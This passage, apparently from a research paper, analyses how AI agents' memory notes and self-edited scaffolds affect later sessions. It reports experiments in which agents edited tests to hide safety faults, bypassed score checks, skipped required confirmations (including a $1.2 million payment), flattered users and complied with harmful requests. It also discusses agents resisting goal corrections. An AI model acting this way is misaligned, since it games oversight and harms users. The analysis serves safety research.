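In all three systems, the benchmark score is outside the part the agent can edit. ACE also uses counts on each playbook entry as an internal measure, and the model that supplies these counts has just read the playbook. A persuasive entry could therefore receive a high count without improving any answer.

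Putting the scoring program outside the editable code does not protect the score if the program reads a record that the editable code produces. The record then lies on a path from the edit to the score that does not go through performance, like the status note in the previous section. In a separate experiment described in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, an agent got a perfect score by bypassing a check whose code it could not see, without fixing the problem the check was meant to detect.

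Many scaffolds also contain checks that help the agent work and have no direct role in the score. In the robot scaffold of Wang and colleagues, an evaluator judges each movement, and the robot tries again if the evaluator reports a failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the evaluator is right with probability $\alpha$, the chance of a real success within $k$ attempts is

$$p\alpha\,\frac{1 - r^k}{1 - r}, \qquad r = p(1-\alpha) + (1-p)\alpha,$$

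where $r$ is the chance of a retry. With $p = 0.6$ and three attempts, an evaluator that is right 90% of the time raises the success rate to 0.86, while one that guesses lowers it to 0.53. An agent scored on real successes would gain by making this evaluator more accurate. If the score instead counted the evaluator's own verdicts, the agent would gain by making it approve everything.

A check can also depend on what the agent writes. In *BOXBOX* (2026), a method for rewriting scaffolds added a rule that agents could not submit faster code until they had recorded timings and evidence of correctness. The check read this record and inspected the code repository, so there is a causal path from the agent's report to permission to submit. The study also found that further rounds of rewriting did not reliably improve results.

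### The proposer and the search

An influence diagram assigns each decision to an optimiser, which in these systems could be either the model that proposes edits or the outer search that decides which edits to keep. If we treat the search as the decision-maker, its decision is which scaffold to keep, its utility is the score, and the model's proposals are chance nodes. If we treat the model as the decision-maker, $W_1$ is its decision, and we need some reason to believe that it pursues the score, which the instruction to improve performance might provide.

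The source of the improvement seems to differ between systems. Without an archive, the DGM still proposed edits from its test logs, but no search selected among them by score, and it improved only from 20% to 23% on SWE-bench. With the search, and with the starting agent making all the edits, it reached 39%, so selection seems to account for most of the gain. ACE has no such search, so nearly all of its 17-point gain on AppWorld came from the proposing model and the feedback it received. In DGM-Hyperagents, the transferred editing part clearly mattered, but an earlier search had selected it.

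In *VERSE* (2026), the selected scaffold scored 37.1% on a benchmark of command-line tasks whether or not the proposing model could edit its own scaffold. The score was 39.3% when the model could also try out a draft edit before submitting it. Each figure comes from a single run of the method, so this is weak evidence that proposing models need a way to test their edits.

Searching for the highest-scoring scaffold also selects for luck. If 80 scaffolds all had a true success rate of 30% and each attempted 50 tasks, the best-scoring one would score about 46% by chance. This may partly explain why the DGM gained 24 points on the Polyglot tasks used in the search but only 16.5 on the full benchmark.

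*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule. A frozen model proposes edits to its own scaffold, and the search keeps an edit only if it raises the number of solved tasks in at least one of two sets and lowers it in neither. The model sees records from only one set, and the other is hidden. All nine combinations of model and benchmark improved on both sets, with overall gains between 3.5 and 40.6 percentage points. However, the search used the hidden set to choose edits, so that set is not an independent test of the improvement.

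The search can select edits that distort the score even if the model never intends to make them. Suppose 2% of proposals accidentally make the scoring program more lenient. The chance of at least one such edit in 80 proposals is $1 - 0.98^{80} \approx 0.80$, and a search that keeps the highest-scoring scaffold will tend to keep it. A model that deliberately made half its proposals this way would have a 0.875 chance of producing one within three attempts. The surviving scaffold could look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would need to examine the rejected proposals too, and check whether such edits become more common when the model can see that they would raise the score.

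## How notes change later behaviour without any motive to do so

A note can greatly change what later sessions do even when neither the agent that wrote it nor any search over scaffolds gains from the change. This effect is easy to mistake for an incentive because, in the two-session diagram, both depend on the path from the write to the later action.

### Effects and reasons

The effect of a note $w$ on a later action $a$ is the difference the note makes to that action's probability, compared with writing nothing:

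$$P(A_2 = a \mid \mathrm{do}(W_1 = w)) - P(A_2 = a \mid \mathrm{do}(W_1 = \varnothing)).$$

This formula does not include utility. The writer has an incentive to cause the change only if it also gains utility through that change. A large effect, even a very harmful one, therefore doesn't show that the writer had a reason to cause it.

The path test of Everitt and colleagues already excludes side effects with no path to utility. A notes file usually has such a path because notes are useful for many things, so we still need to separate the effects that gave the writer a reason to write from those that didn't.

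*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to distinguish intended outcomes from side effects. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would become just as good once that action was guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob would not start the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway, so he intends to get the money. He would still start it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so the car's destruction is a side effect. An intended outcome must lie on a path from the decision to utility, as in the test for control incentives, but not every outcome on such a path is intended.

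Suppose session 1 writes a note that the user doesn't want to be asked for confirmation. The note saves the user 20 interruptions during later clean-up jobs, and avoiding each one is worth 0.1. It also raises the chance that a later session sends out a faulty payment run unchecked from 1% to 79%. A writer that values only the saved interruptions gains 2 from the note. It would gain the same 2 if the payment run were certain to go unchecked with or without the note, so the unchecked payment run is a side effect. If the writer also counted a loss of 50 for sending the faulty payment run unchecked, the note would lower its expected utility by $0.78 \times 50 - 2 = 37$, and an optimal writer would leave the note out or word it more narrowly.

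### Harmless chores and high stakes

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) measured effects like this in five Claude models and GPT-5.6. In each experiment, an agent first completes a harmless task and writes a note, after a reminder that notes can help the user in future sessions. A new session of the same model then receives a task where the lesson from the first does not apply. It starts with no memory, the raw transcript of the first session, or the note. The scaffold puts the memory directly into the context, so retrieval does not affect the results.

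In the experiment on unchecked actions, the first task was one of 20 small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked the user to confirm, the user objected in one of six ways, for example by saying "you don't need to keep asking me". The later tasks were simulated, and a model judge rated their stakes at a median of 9 out of 10, compared with 2 for the chores. In 200 of the later tasks, inspecting the environment revealed a reason to ask the user before acting. In another 100, no user was available, but an optional check would have revealed a problem.

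Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped the required check in less than 1% of episodes. With their own notes, Sonnet 4.6 skipped it in 66–81% and Opus 4.7 in 35–58%, depending on the set of tasks. The effect also appeared outside coding. The table gives the percentage of unsafe actions on 100 everyday tasks in which the agent should have asked the user.

| Model | No memory | Raw transcript | Own note |
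|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4 | 33.7 | 79.0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.6 | 22.6 | 57.6 |
| Sonnet 5 | 10.9 | 13.7 | 39.1 |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.3 | 17.0 | 16.1 |
| Fable 5 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 4.8 |

In one case, Sonnet 4.6 deleted some benchmark results and noted that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". Its later task was to apply a payment configuration that would send about \$1.2 million to an unverified account. It applied the configuration in all 10 runs with the note and in none of the 10 without it, although the system prompt in every run told it to be careful with irreversible actions.

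### Errors in writing and errors in reading

Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways in which an agent can carry a lesson too far. Let $\mathrm{sc}(H)$ be the situations in which the lesson of the first session's history $H$ is appropriate, $\mathrm{sc}(m)$ the situations that the memory $m$ covers as worded, and $\mathrm{sc}_\pi(m)$ the situations in which agent $\pi$ acts on it. The agent overgeneralises when writing if the wording covers too much:

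$$\mathrm{sc}(m) \setminus \mathrm{sc}(H) \neq \varnothing.$$

If the agent acts on the memory in a situation $x$ where the lesson is not appropriate, it has either followed an overbroad note, when $x$ is in $\mathrm{sc}(m)$, or overgeneralised when reading, when $x$ is outside $\mathrm{sc}(m)$.

Their minimal example has one context, $c_0$, in which acting without asking is right, and others in which it is harmful. A note can keep the context, $(\text{act}, c_0)$, or drop it, $(\text{act}, \cdot)$. A reader that follows the wording exactly does no harm with the first note, but with the second it does harm whenever the context is not $c_0$. If 30% of later tasks are outside $c_0$, dropping the context raises its rate of harmful actions from 0 to 0.3. Unlike memories that degrade through repeated rewriting, the second note still gives the right action for the original context and has lost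 only the condition that limited it. The other possible error is for a reader to receive the first note and still act without asking outside $c_0$.

In the two-session diagram, the writing error is in the rule for $W_1$, which determines how the note depends on what session 1 observed and did. The reading error is in the rule for $A_2$, which determines how session 2 responds to $M_2$ once the text is in its context. A raw transcript records the history itself, so $\mathrm{sc}(m) = \mathrm{sc}(H)$, and any inappropriate action it causes is a reading error.

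Both errors occurred. In the table, transcripts alone raised Sonnet 4.6's rate to 34%, and they were as harmful as notes for Opus 4.8. In 47 tasks, the agent had to apply a batch of decisions marked as reviewed, one of which was harmful. Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely about 83% of the time on these tasks with either form of memory. To look for errors made when writing notes, a model judge compared 599 notes with the instructions they were based on. Its five-level scale ran from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible actions that affect others. It rated 93% of the notes broader than the instruction, by about two levels on average.

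How broadly a note was worded was a poor predictor of the harm it did. Notes at the lower three levels of breadth led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% at the top level. GPT-5.6 wrote a standing rule in only 15% of its notes about confirmation, while the Claude models did so in 69–94%, yet GPT-5.6's notes still raised its unsafe-action rate on every set of tasks. Notes also led agents to skip checks they could have run without the user. A rule against asking for confirmation doesn't strictly cover those checks, so some of this is probably due to agents misreading the notes.

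Correcting one error can leave much of the harm in place. Suppose 90% of notes drop their context, session 2 acts on these 85% of the time, and it wrongly extends the remaining notes 35% of the time. Its rate of unsafe actions is

$$0.9 \times 0.85 + 0.1 \times 0.35 = 0.80.$$

The rate would fall to 0.35 if every note kept its context, but only to 0.77 if session 2 never went beyond a note's wording.

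How much of the harm counts as an error in writing the notes depends on what the user meant. "You don't need to keep asking me" could express a general preference. If so, a broad note records it correctly, and the mistake is applying it to a payment of \$1.2 million. Liang and colleagues decided in advance that the later tasks were outside the scope of the first. That seems right for the actions but less clearly right for the wording of the notes.

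### Test repairs and feedback

In the experiments on cheating, agents first spent ten sessions repairing outdated tests. The code was correct and read-only, so changing the test was the right repair, and the notes often recorded this as a procedure. In 50 of the later tasks, the test was correct and the code for a safeguard was broken, such as a permission check that let an unknown role delete data. The agent should have left the failing test alone and reported the problem. Liang and colleagues counted how often the agent instead changed the test so that the test no longer detected the fault.

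They also used ImpossibleBench, a benchmark of coding tasks whose tests contradict the specification. An agent can pass these tests only by cheating, and the prompt forbids modifying them. The first three columns of the table show percentages of episodes, and the last shows the increase in percentage points over the same model without memory.

| Model | Fault hidden, no memory | Fault hidden, transcripts | Fault hidden, own note | Increase in ImpossibleBench cheating with own note |
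|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11.0 | 44.7 | 78.0 | 4 |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 82.3 | 16 |
| Opus 4.7 | 12.0 | 9.0 | 76.8 | 19 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 41.2 | 45 |
| Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 5.3 | 1 |

Sonnet 5 almost never hid a fault after reading the transcripts of its ten repairs, but usually did after reading its own note about them. Most of the harm here seems to come from turning the experience into a rule, such as the instruction in one note to apply the repair every time the pattern appeared.

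Opus 4.8's cheating rate on ImpossibleBench rose from 29% to 74%, while Fable 5's barely changed, from 18% to 19%. In one run, Opus 4.8 first wrote that the task was unlike the ones in its notes. After a failed submission, it decided the task matched them exactly and edited the test.

The contrast between the two models is less sharp than these figures suggest, because Liang and colleagues counted runs that reached the 300-message limit as honest. Among finished runs, Fable 5's rate rose from 22% to 34%, and Opus 4.8's from 60% to 95%. Neither comparison isolates memory's effect on the rate, because memory also affected how many runs finished. Results could also depend heavily on individual notes, since each model had only six at each stage. Opus 4.8 hid faults in 8% of episodes with notes from five repair sessions, 41% with notes from ten and 18% with notes from fifteen.

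Notes about feedback could make later judgments too lenient or too harsh. With notes from conversations in which users had asked for kindness after a painful event, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's poem to a better one 55% of the time, up from 21%, and missed 29% of errors in the user's mathematics, up from 22%. With notes from conversations in which users had complained that uncritical feedback had let them down, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in about 60% of 40 sound arguments, up from about 1%.

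Liang and colleagues built these tasks to provoke the failure, so the rates do not measure how often it happens in ordinary use. The first sessions were short and followed scripts, whereas deployed agents retrieve from many memories built up with real users. Five of the six models come from Anthropic. The experiments do not explain why raw transcripts do so much harm on batch tasks.

### Claims that users make and agents save

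An agent can also make an error at write time by recording a user's opinion as established fact. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "persistent sycophancy" for cases where an agent saves a claim it accepted from the user and a later session relies on it. The paper takes half of these user claims from *PersistBench* (2026), which gives models finished memories, but lets the agent decide what to save.

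Each of the 1,600 tasks starts with a five-turn chat in which the user makes a doubtful claim. The user then opens a new chat and asks three neutral questions. In one task, the user says that nobody should ever discard belongings and recommends a method called Sentimental Archiving. The agent records this as a preference. When the user later asks for a decluttering guide for clients, the agent tells the clients to catalogue every item.

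Mao and colleagues ran 16 models on two agent frameworks, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. When the agent had saved a user's claim, its later answers failed in 68.1% of cases, compared with 35.6% when it hadn't. Most of the failed answers sided with the claim or treated it as fact. In 38.8% of runs, the agent recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for example as a stable preference or a background fact. In 25%, the record also left out that the claim came from the user.

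The gap of 32.5 points may overstate the effect of saving, because the agent chose which claims to save and may have saved those it was already inclined to accept. Comparing runs of the same task reduces the gap to 28.4 points but doesn't fully remove this problem. An intervention with the model MiniMax-M3 on Hermes-Agent gives better evidence. A strong instruction against saving the claim lowered the share of claims saved from 22.8% to 14.2% and the failure rate from 35.3% to 29.3%.

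Saving fewer claims cannot account for all of that drop. The failure rate for unsaved claims was 30.0%, which implies about 53% for saved ones. Reducing the share of claims saved by 8.6 percentage points should therefore have lowered the overall failure rate by about 2 points, not 6. The remaining notes also presented claims less authoritatively, which may explain some of the difference.

Newer models failed less often but were still affected by what they saved. In four model families, the latest generation failed in 40.8% of runs when it had saved the claim and 16.8% when it hadn't. Earlier models failed in 75.9% and 47.3% of runs, respectively. The ratio between the two rates is larger for the newer models, but the difference is slightly smaller, at 24 percentage points compared with 28.6.

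### Lessons from successful tasks

Harm can also follow when the agent doesn't decide to write anything. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies scaffolds that distil lessons from completed tasks and retrieve them later. In the two-session diagram, these lessons belong to $E$, the edits that the scaffold makes. The completed tasks were all harmless, but the lessons made agents more likely to carry out harmful requests. On a benchmark of browser tasks, the rate rose from 37% to 51% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 22% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

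Longer prompts do not explain the rise. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length, the rates were 38% and 17%. They attribute the rise to lessons that describe how to complete tasks but never when to refuse. Adding lessons from refusals limited the rise but reduced success on harmless tasks. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) had reported a larger effect in a coding agent, whose success rate on harmful requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6% after it accumulated memory.

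A note's effect can change even when its text stays the same. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 20 tasks for which the agent had earlier written itself a workflow note, then surrounded that note with up to 20,000 tokens of routine, unrelated memories. In all seven combinations of model and platform, agents exposed secret credentials more often as the memory grew. GPT-5.4's rate reached 10% on one platform and 30% on another, or only two and six tasks. Since the workflow note did not change, the increase must come from how the agent read it among the other memories in the later session.

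### Inferring motives from effects

Giving a session a note, a transcript or nothing is an intervention on $M_2$. These experiments are therefore good evidence for the arrow from the store to the later action, and they measure its strength for particular models. They did not vary what the writer stood to gain, so they provide no direct evidence about incentives on the store. The notes about feedback favoured users who had asked for kindness and worked against those who had asked for rigour. A writer that extends the user's latest request would produce this pattern without any hidden aim.

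An agent may still have an incentive when it reads the note. On ImpossibleBench, session 2 may have a reason to make the tests pass, and the note affects how it tries to do so. That gives session 2 an incentive to alter the tests, but it doesn't follow that session 1 had an incentive to alter session 2's behaviour.

The results don't rule out a motive either. An agent that wanted its later sessions to escape supervision might also write "do not ask for confirmation", and the note would have the same effect. The note and its effects aren't enough to identify a motive, so a test for one has to change what the writer gains and check whether the notes change.

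The path test for incentives also does not rule out such effects. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence its later goals, but it can still write a note that changes them by accident. Redwood Research's argument about values spreading through shared memory relied on writers that wanted influence. If notes about values affected readers as strongly as these notes about confirmation and test repairs did, a value could spread even if no writer wanted influence. However, none of these experiments tested whether a reader passes on what it has adopted.

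## When training gives a model reason to shape its later contexts

The path test describes what an optimal policy would gain, but real models are not optimal. Training moves a model towards an optimal policy by making outputs more likely when reward follows them. Training can therefore teach a model to shape its later contexts only if the reward credited to a write depends partly on what happens after a later session reads what was written.

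Let $G$ be the reward that training credits to the write $W_1$. Policy-gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, change the weights $\theta$ on average in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,G\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(w_1 \mid o_1, a_1)\,\big].$$

The gradient is the change that would make the write $w_1$ more likely, and $G$ determines how strongly training applies it. If the write has no effect on $G$, these changes cancel on average, so training favours no note over any other.

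### Three training regimes

Suppose writing a useful note takes time that lowers a session's own score by 0.5, but the note raises the next session's score by 1. An agent works through a long series of sessions. Whatever it finds in the store, it writes a note with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, where $\theta$ is now a single number. If training credits each session only with its own score, the average change in $\theta$ is proportional to $-0.5\,p(1-p)$, and the agent gradually stops writing notes. If training adds the next session's score, the average change is proportional to

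$$(1 - 0.5)\,p(1-p) = 0.5\,p(1-p),$$

and the agent comes to write a note almost every time. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which a write with a small immediate cost is worth making if it helps enough later.

Feedback during deployment can also change what an agent does while its weights stay frozen, by determining which stored text survives.

| Regime | What changes | Paths that training or selection reinforces |
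|---|---|---|
| Reward ends with each session | Weights | $A_1 \rightarrow S_2 \rightarrow U_1$ and $A_2 \rightarrow S_3 \rightarrow U_2$ |
| Reward summed over sessions that share a store | Weights | Both of those, and $W_1 \rightarrow M_2 \rightarrow A_2 \rightarrow S_3 \rightarrow U_2$ |
| Deployment feedback selects memories or scaffolds | Stored text and code | $M_2 \rightarrow A_2 \rightarrow S_3 \rightarrow U_2$ |

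When each session is rewarded separately, the model can still learn to use notes well, because reading them improves the current session's score. But it doesn't learn to write them, so any habit of writing notes must come from earlier training or from the prompt.

Training on reward summed over sessions reinforces any note that raises the later score, whether the note informs its reader or steers it. If the reader in the shipping example checks only when the stated risk is 0.5 or more, exaggerating a risk of 0.3 gains 1.3, so training would favour the exaggeration. But if both sessions run on the same weights, training also changes the reader, and it might correct the misplaced threshold first, which would remove the reason to exaggerate.

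Selection can happen during deployment even if no session has goals about the future. Suppose a shared store keeps copies of each note in proportion to the scores of the sessions that read it. Sessions average 0.8 with one kind of note and 0.6 with the rest. The ratio of that kind to other notes grows by a factor of 4/3 each round, so if it starts as 1% of the store, it makes up 15% after 10 rounds and 76% after 20. It spreads equally fast whether it improves the work or only raises the grader's scores. *Actions Should EARN Their Credit* (2026) describes a related system in which a frozen model attempts one task repeatedly. Its memory turns feedback from earlier attempts into numerical credits for actions, which guide its choices in later attempts.

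### Hidden incentives

A learner may still take the future into account when each step is credited only with its own reward. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learning algorithms that change the distribution of their own later inputs. They call an incentive present if the behaviour would improve performance, revealed if the learner would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner actually behaves that way. The path test is a check for incentives that could be present, and the training method determines which of them are revealed.

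In their main test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, the same payoffs as in the note example. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per round, and one that always defects earns −0.5. The training counted only the immediate reward, which was meant to make the agent defect.

With ordinary training, agents almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Each learner's training still counted only the immediate reward, yet agents now often cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. The replacement step compares whole learners, and those that had cooperated were getting higher rewards because of their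 earlier moves.

Cooperation appeared even when replacement followed every round, so a longer horizon can't be the whole explanation. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, which makes its current reward higher. Q-learning can make a similar mistake without any outer loop. It estimates the value of each action from the rewards that accompany that action, and because the agent tends to repeat its actions, cooperation often coincides with the reward for having cooperated before. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time.

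Krueger and colleagues also tried moving each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that its cooperation benefited another learner. This "context swapping" brought cooperation close to the level of ordinary training in most settings. It didn't work in their simulated news recommender, where population-based training had made users' interests drift faster and further. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders trained with population-based training caused more drift than equally accurate ones trained without it, so better predictions don't fully explain the extra drift.

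Something similar could happen with language models if a developer trains several versions on single sessions and keeps the one that does best on a benchmark that spans many sessions. This would favour versions whose earlier sessions had left good notes. The effect would probably be weak if the developer had only a few versions to compare. The agents in the prisoner's dilemma had a single adjustable parameter, so the experiment shows that the mechanism exists but not how strong it would be in large models.

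### Reinforcement learning of memory operations

The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes a shift from hand-designed memory rules to training models directly to manage their memory. Much of this training covers only one task. In *MEM1* (2025), a model answering questions by web search keeps rewriting a running summary as its memory. According to *MemPO* (2026), MEM1's reinforcement learning has no separate objective for the memory, and MemPO adds one.

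*Memex(RL)* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to replace its growing context with a short summary and an index, and to keep the full text in an outside store. The agent chooses what to archive, how to label it and when to retrieve it. Because a well-chosen label may help only many steps later, the training uses reward shaping to encourage good use of this memory within a limited context. The paper reports that the agent completed more tasks with a much smaller working context.

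*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) gave agents ordinary file tools and rewarded only success on the task. Part of each task depended on information from before a break in the context. Its 4-billion-parameter model had the highest average success rate across four environments, ahead of untrained memory systems and learned compaction. The memory lasted for one episode and served one user. Training of this kind can reinforce the path from a write to a later context, but it gives the model no reason to influence the next task.

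Yan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory-R1*, trained a model to add, update or delete memory entries as it reads conversations that span many sessions. After each operation, a frozen model answers a question from the stored entries, and the model being trained receives a reward of 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise. In influence-diagram terms, the later session is a chance node with a fixed policy. They trained the answering model separately with the same reward. With 152 training questions, the complete system scored 43.1 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answers, compared with 30.6 for Mem0, an untrained memory system. A system trained to imitate how GPT-5 handles memory and questions scored 39.5, so reinforcement learning gained only 3.6 points over imitation.

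*Memory-R2* (Yan, Bahloul and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest case of reward across sessions. Training covers up to 32 sessions that share one store. At the end, a fixed model answers questions from the final store, and each session earns the score on questions about its own content, minus a penalty if the store grows too large. A fact noted in session 3 therefore earns this reward only if later updates preserve it.

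Rewards over so many sessions are noisy. By session 20, different training runs have different stores, so a high score may reflect the store a session started with rather than what the model wrote during that session. The method therefore also replays some sessions several times from the same saved store and compares the results. The table shows how two parts of the training affected performance.

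| Training | F1 | Required evidence missing from the store |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, lengthened in stages from 8 to 32 sessions | 49.7 | 6.7% |
| No replays from a shared store | 46.6 | 10.2% |
| No gradual lengthening | 24.1 | 46.5% |

Training over a long horizon does not guarantee that a model learns to exploit it. When the horizon was not lengthened gradually, early mistakes spread through the memory store, and performance rose and then collapsed.

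With the same base model, F1 was 50.6, compared with 43.1 for Memory-R1, although the two papers divided the conversations into training and test sets slightly differently. Testing the writer with different readers is more informative. Training the writer raised F1 from 30.6 to 49.7 with the reader used in training, and from 26.4 to 45.2 with a much smaller reader that had no such training. The gains are almost equal, so the writer had probably learned to record useful facts rather than to exploit one reader's habits. We would expect this here, because the conversations were fixed in advance and the questions were about facts, which left little room for steering.

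Other methods give each write more specific credit. *HiMPO* (2026) compares the probability the model assigns to the correct answer with the new memory and with the old one, holding the rest of the context fixed. This resembles the definition of a control incentive, which also replaces one variable and leaves other effects alone. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026) argues that giving every write the final score rewards irrelevant writes and penalises correct ones that accompany a mistake. Its rewards depend on whether a stored fact can be recovered, whether the store contains irrelevant text, and whether later answers recover the evidence. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) combines later success with rewards for a compact store and for updates that a verifier rates as safe. The verifier adds a path from the store to reward that bypasses the later answer, so the writer could also gain reward by writing text that the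 verifier scores highly.

### Testing whether writes adapt

A model that writes helpful notes may be responding to how later sessions use them, or it may only be repeating a habit. Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt if their actions had different effects. This definition suggests a test in which researchers change how later sessions use the notes, let the model learn about the change, and check whether it then writes different notes.

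In the server example, the scaffold could swap "north" and "south" in every note before session 2 reads it. Session 2 would then always fail if session 1 keeps naming the working server, and always succeed if session 1 names the broken one. The table gives this and three other variations.

| Change | What a system that adapts would write |
|---|---|
| The scaffold swaps the server names | The name of the broken server |
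| No later session reads the store | Nothing, if writing takes effort |
| The scaffold swaps the names, but session 2's choice no longer affects the score | No consistent reversal |
| In the shipping example, the reader begins to check only at a stated risk of 0.5 or more | An exaggerated figure when the risk is 0.3 |

The third row uses Kenton and colleagues' way of separating means from ends. In their example, a mouse adapts to how slippery the ice is, but would stop adapting if its position no longer affected whether it found the cheese. The last row tests for steering, since a writer that only informs would still report 0.3.

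A positive result would be a change in what the system writes that restores the score, appears only after the system has had a chance to learn, and disappears when the later choice stops mattering. A change in wording alone would not count. A negative result is harder to interpret, because the system might have an incentive but too little capacity or training to act on it.

The system can learn about the change through retraining, which tests the training process and the model together, or through its context, which tests the frozen model. Showing the frozen model records of earlier notes and their outcomes would be a better test than announcing the change. A model that reads "later sessions will see the names swapped" might reverse its notes because it treats the sentence as an instruction.

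Context swapping is a small version of this test. Krueger and colleagues changed who benefited from cooperation, trained the populations again, and found that cooperation mostly disappeared. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the combined system of learners and population-based training had adapted.

The evidence on language models is less direct. Kenton and colleagues apply their method to theoretical examples, such as the mouse and a recommender. The *Memory-R2* experiment changed the reader only after training, so it tested whether the notes suited another reader, not whether the writer would adapt. A full test would retrain the writer with a reader that uses notes differently, such as one that receives the names swapped, and compare the resulting notes.

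### Whether a frozen model can pass

Kenton and colleagues generally don't count a policy with frozen weights as an agent, and they compare it to a thermostat. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would keep working as before, although its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. They therefore count the thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it.

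A commenter on Kenton and colleagues' online summary objects that agents capable of reflection, including people, can change their policy after a single event. Frozen language models may be able to do something similar. Suppose a frozen model reads ten records in which session 2 chose the wrong server after an accurate note, infers that something reverses the names, and starts naming the broken server in its notes. Its weights haven't changed, but it now writes different notes because notes have different effects.

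As with self-modification, the answer depends on whether we treat the records as an observation or as part of the agent. A frozen model can pass only if we treat the records as part of the agent.

Including them seems more useful for judging incentives. A frozen model that passes in this sense could start tailoring its notes to their readers during deployment, even if its training had rewarded only single sessions. A model that fails would need further training, or selection among its notes, before what it wrote changed in that way.

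Gallego's experiment provides partial evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with frozen weights, received a grader's feedback on a series of 12 mixed writing tasks and saved lessons for later ones. It averaged 0.78 on the final task of each type, compared with 0.52 without feedback or memory. The model and its memory store together adapted to the grader's criteria. The experiment did not vary how later sessions used the lessons, so it does not show whether the model would have written them differently if they were going to be used differently.

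## Design changes that remove the incentive and keep the memory

Deleting the store would remove every incentive to influence it, but the agent could then carry no information from one session to the next. Less drastic remedies keep the store and change either an arrow in the two-session diagram or session 1's objective.

### Planning as if the goal will stay the same

A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its later sessions would serve its present goal, so it gains nothing by editing or protecting the goal text. Everitt and colleagues point out that such an agent can be simpler to build, because it doesn't have to predict how a changed goal would alter its later behaviour. A developer could approximate this objective in training by restoring the original goal text before each practice run of session 2.

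However, an agent that is indifferent to its store may neglect it. Suppose session 2 follows whatever goal it finds in the file, and the user is about to change that goal from "repair the tests" to "update the documentation". Session 1 has time to do only one of three things. It can block the change, in which case session 2 repairs six tests; write a note that would help session 2 repair seven tests instead of six; or write a note that would raise session 2's score on the documentation from eight to nine. The columns show what session 1 expects to score under three objectives.

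| What session 1 does | Present goal, knowing that session 2 may not share it (TI-considering) | Present goal, assuming that session 2 will share it (TI-ignoring) | The goal the file would hold if session 1 left it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the user's change | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Writes the note about tests | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| Writes the note about documentation | 0 | 6 | 9 |

The TI-ignoring agent lets the user change the goal, but it writes a note that session 2 can't use, and it has no reason to repair a damaged goal file. The scaffold can instead keep a copy of the goal text and restore it after an accident. Rewarding the agent for guarding the text would again give it a reason to resist the user's edits.

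### Scoring by the goal a safe policy would have left

The last column of the table adapts the counterfactual reward functions that Everitt and colleagues describe. The designers choose a fixed safe policy, and the agent optimises the reward function that would exist if that policy had acted instead. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, the safe policy walks to the user and stays there. The agent can predict that the user would then have corrected the reward function to favour diamonds, so it collects diamonds. Pressing the switches does not change the reward function it optimises.

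For a notes file, the safe policy could be to do session 1's task without touching the goal text. Session 1 then can't change the goal used to score the work. Because session 2 follows the actual file, session 1 still has a reason to influence it, but only to make the file match the text the safe policy would have left. In the example, session 1 therefore lets the user's change go ahead and writes the note about documentation.

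The main weakness is that the agent may disregard a genuine correction. Suppose session 1 finds and reports a security flaw, and the user changes the goal to "fix the flaw". If the safe policy would not have found the flaw, the work is still scored against the goal "repair the tests", and session 1 gains by blocking the change. Everitt and colleagues suggest making the agent TI-ignoring about the process that produces its goal, so that the user can replace that process if it causes trouble.

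The method also needs a prediction of what the user would have done, because a developer who runs the safe policy in a copy of the software still has no copy of the user.

### Leaving out what the agent gains through the store

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, treat both of these designs as special cases of a more general method. They call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to say what state it should be in and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. The agent then evaluates each action as if the delicate part had the value it would have had under some default action. If the delicate part is the goal text $G_2$, session 1 maximises

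$$V(a_1, w_1) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,U_1 + U_2 \;\big|\; \mathrm{do}(a_1,\, w_1,\, G_2 = \bar g)\,\big],$$

where the default text $\bar g$ must not depend on what session 1 actually does. A TI-ignoring agent uses the present text as $\bar g$.

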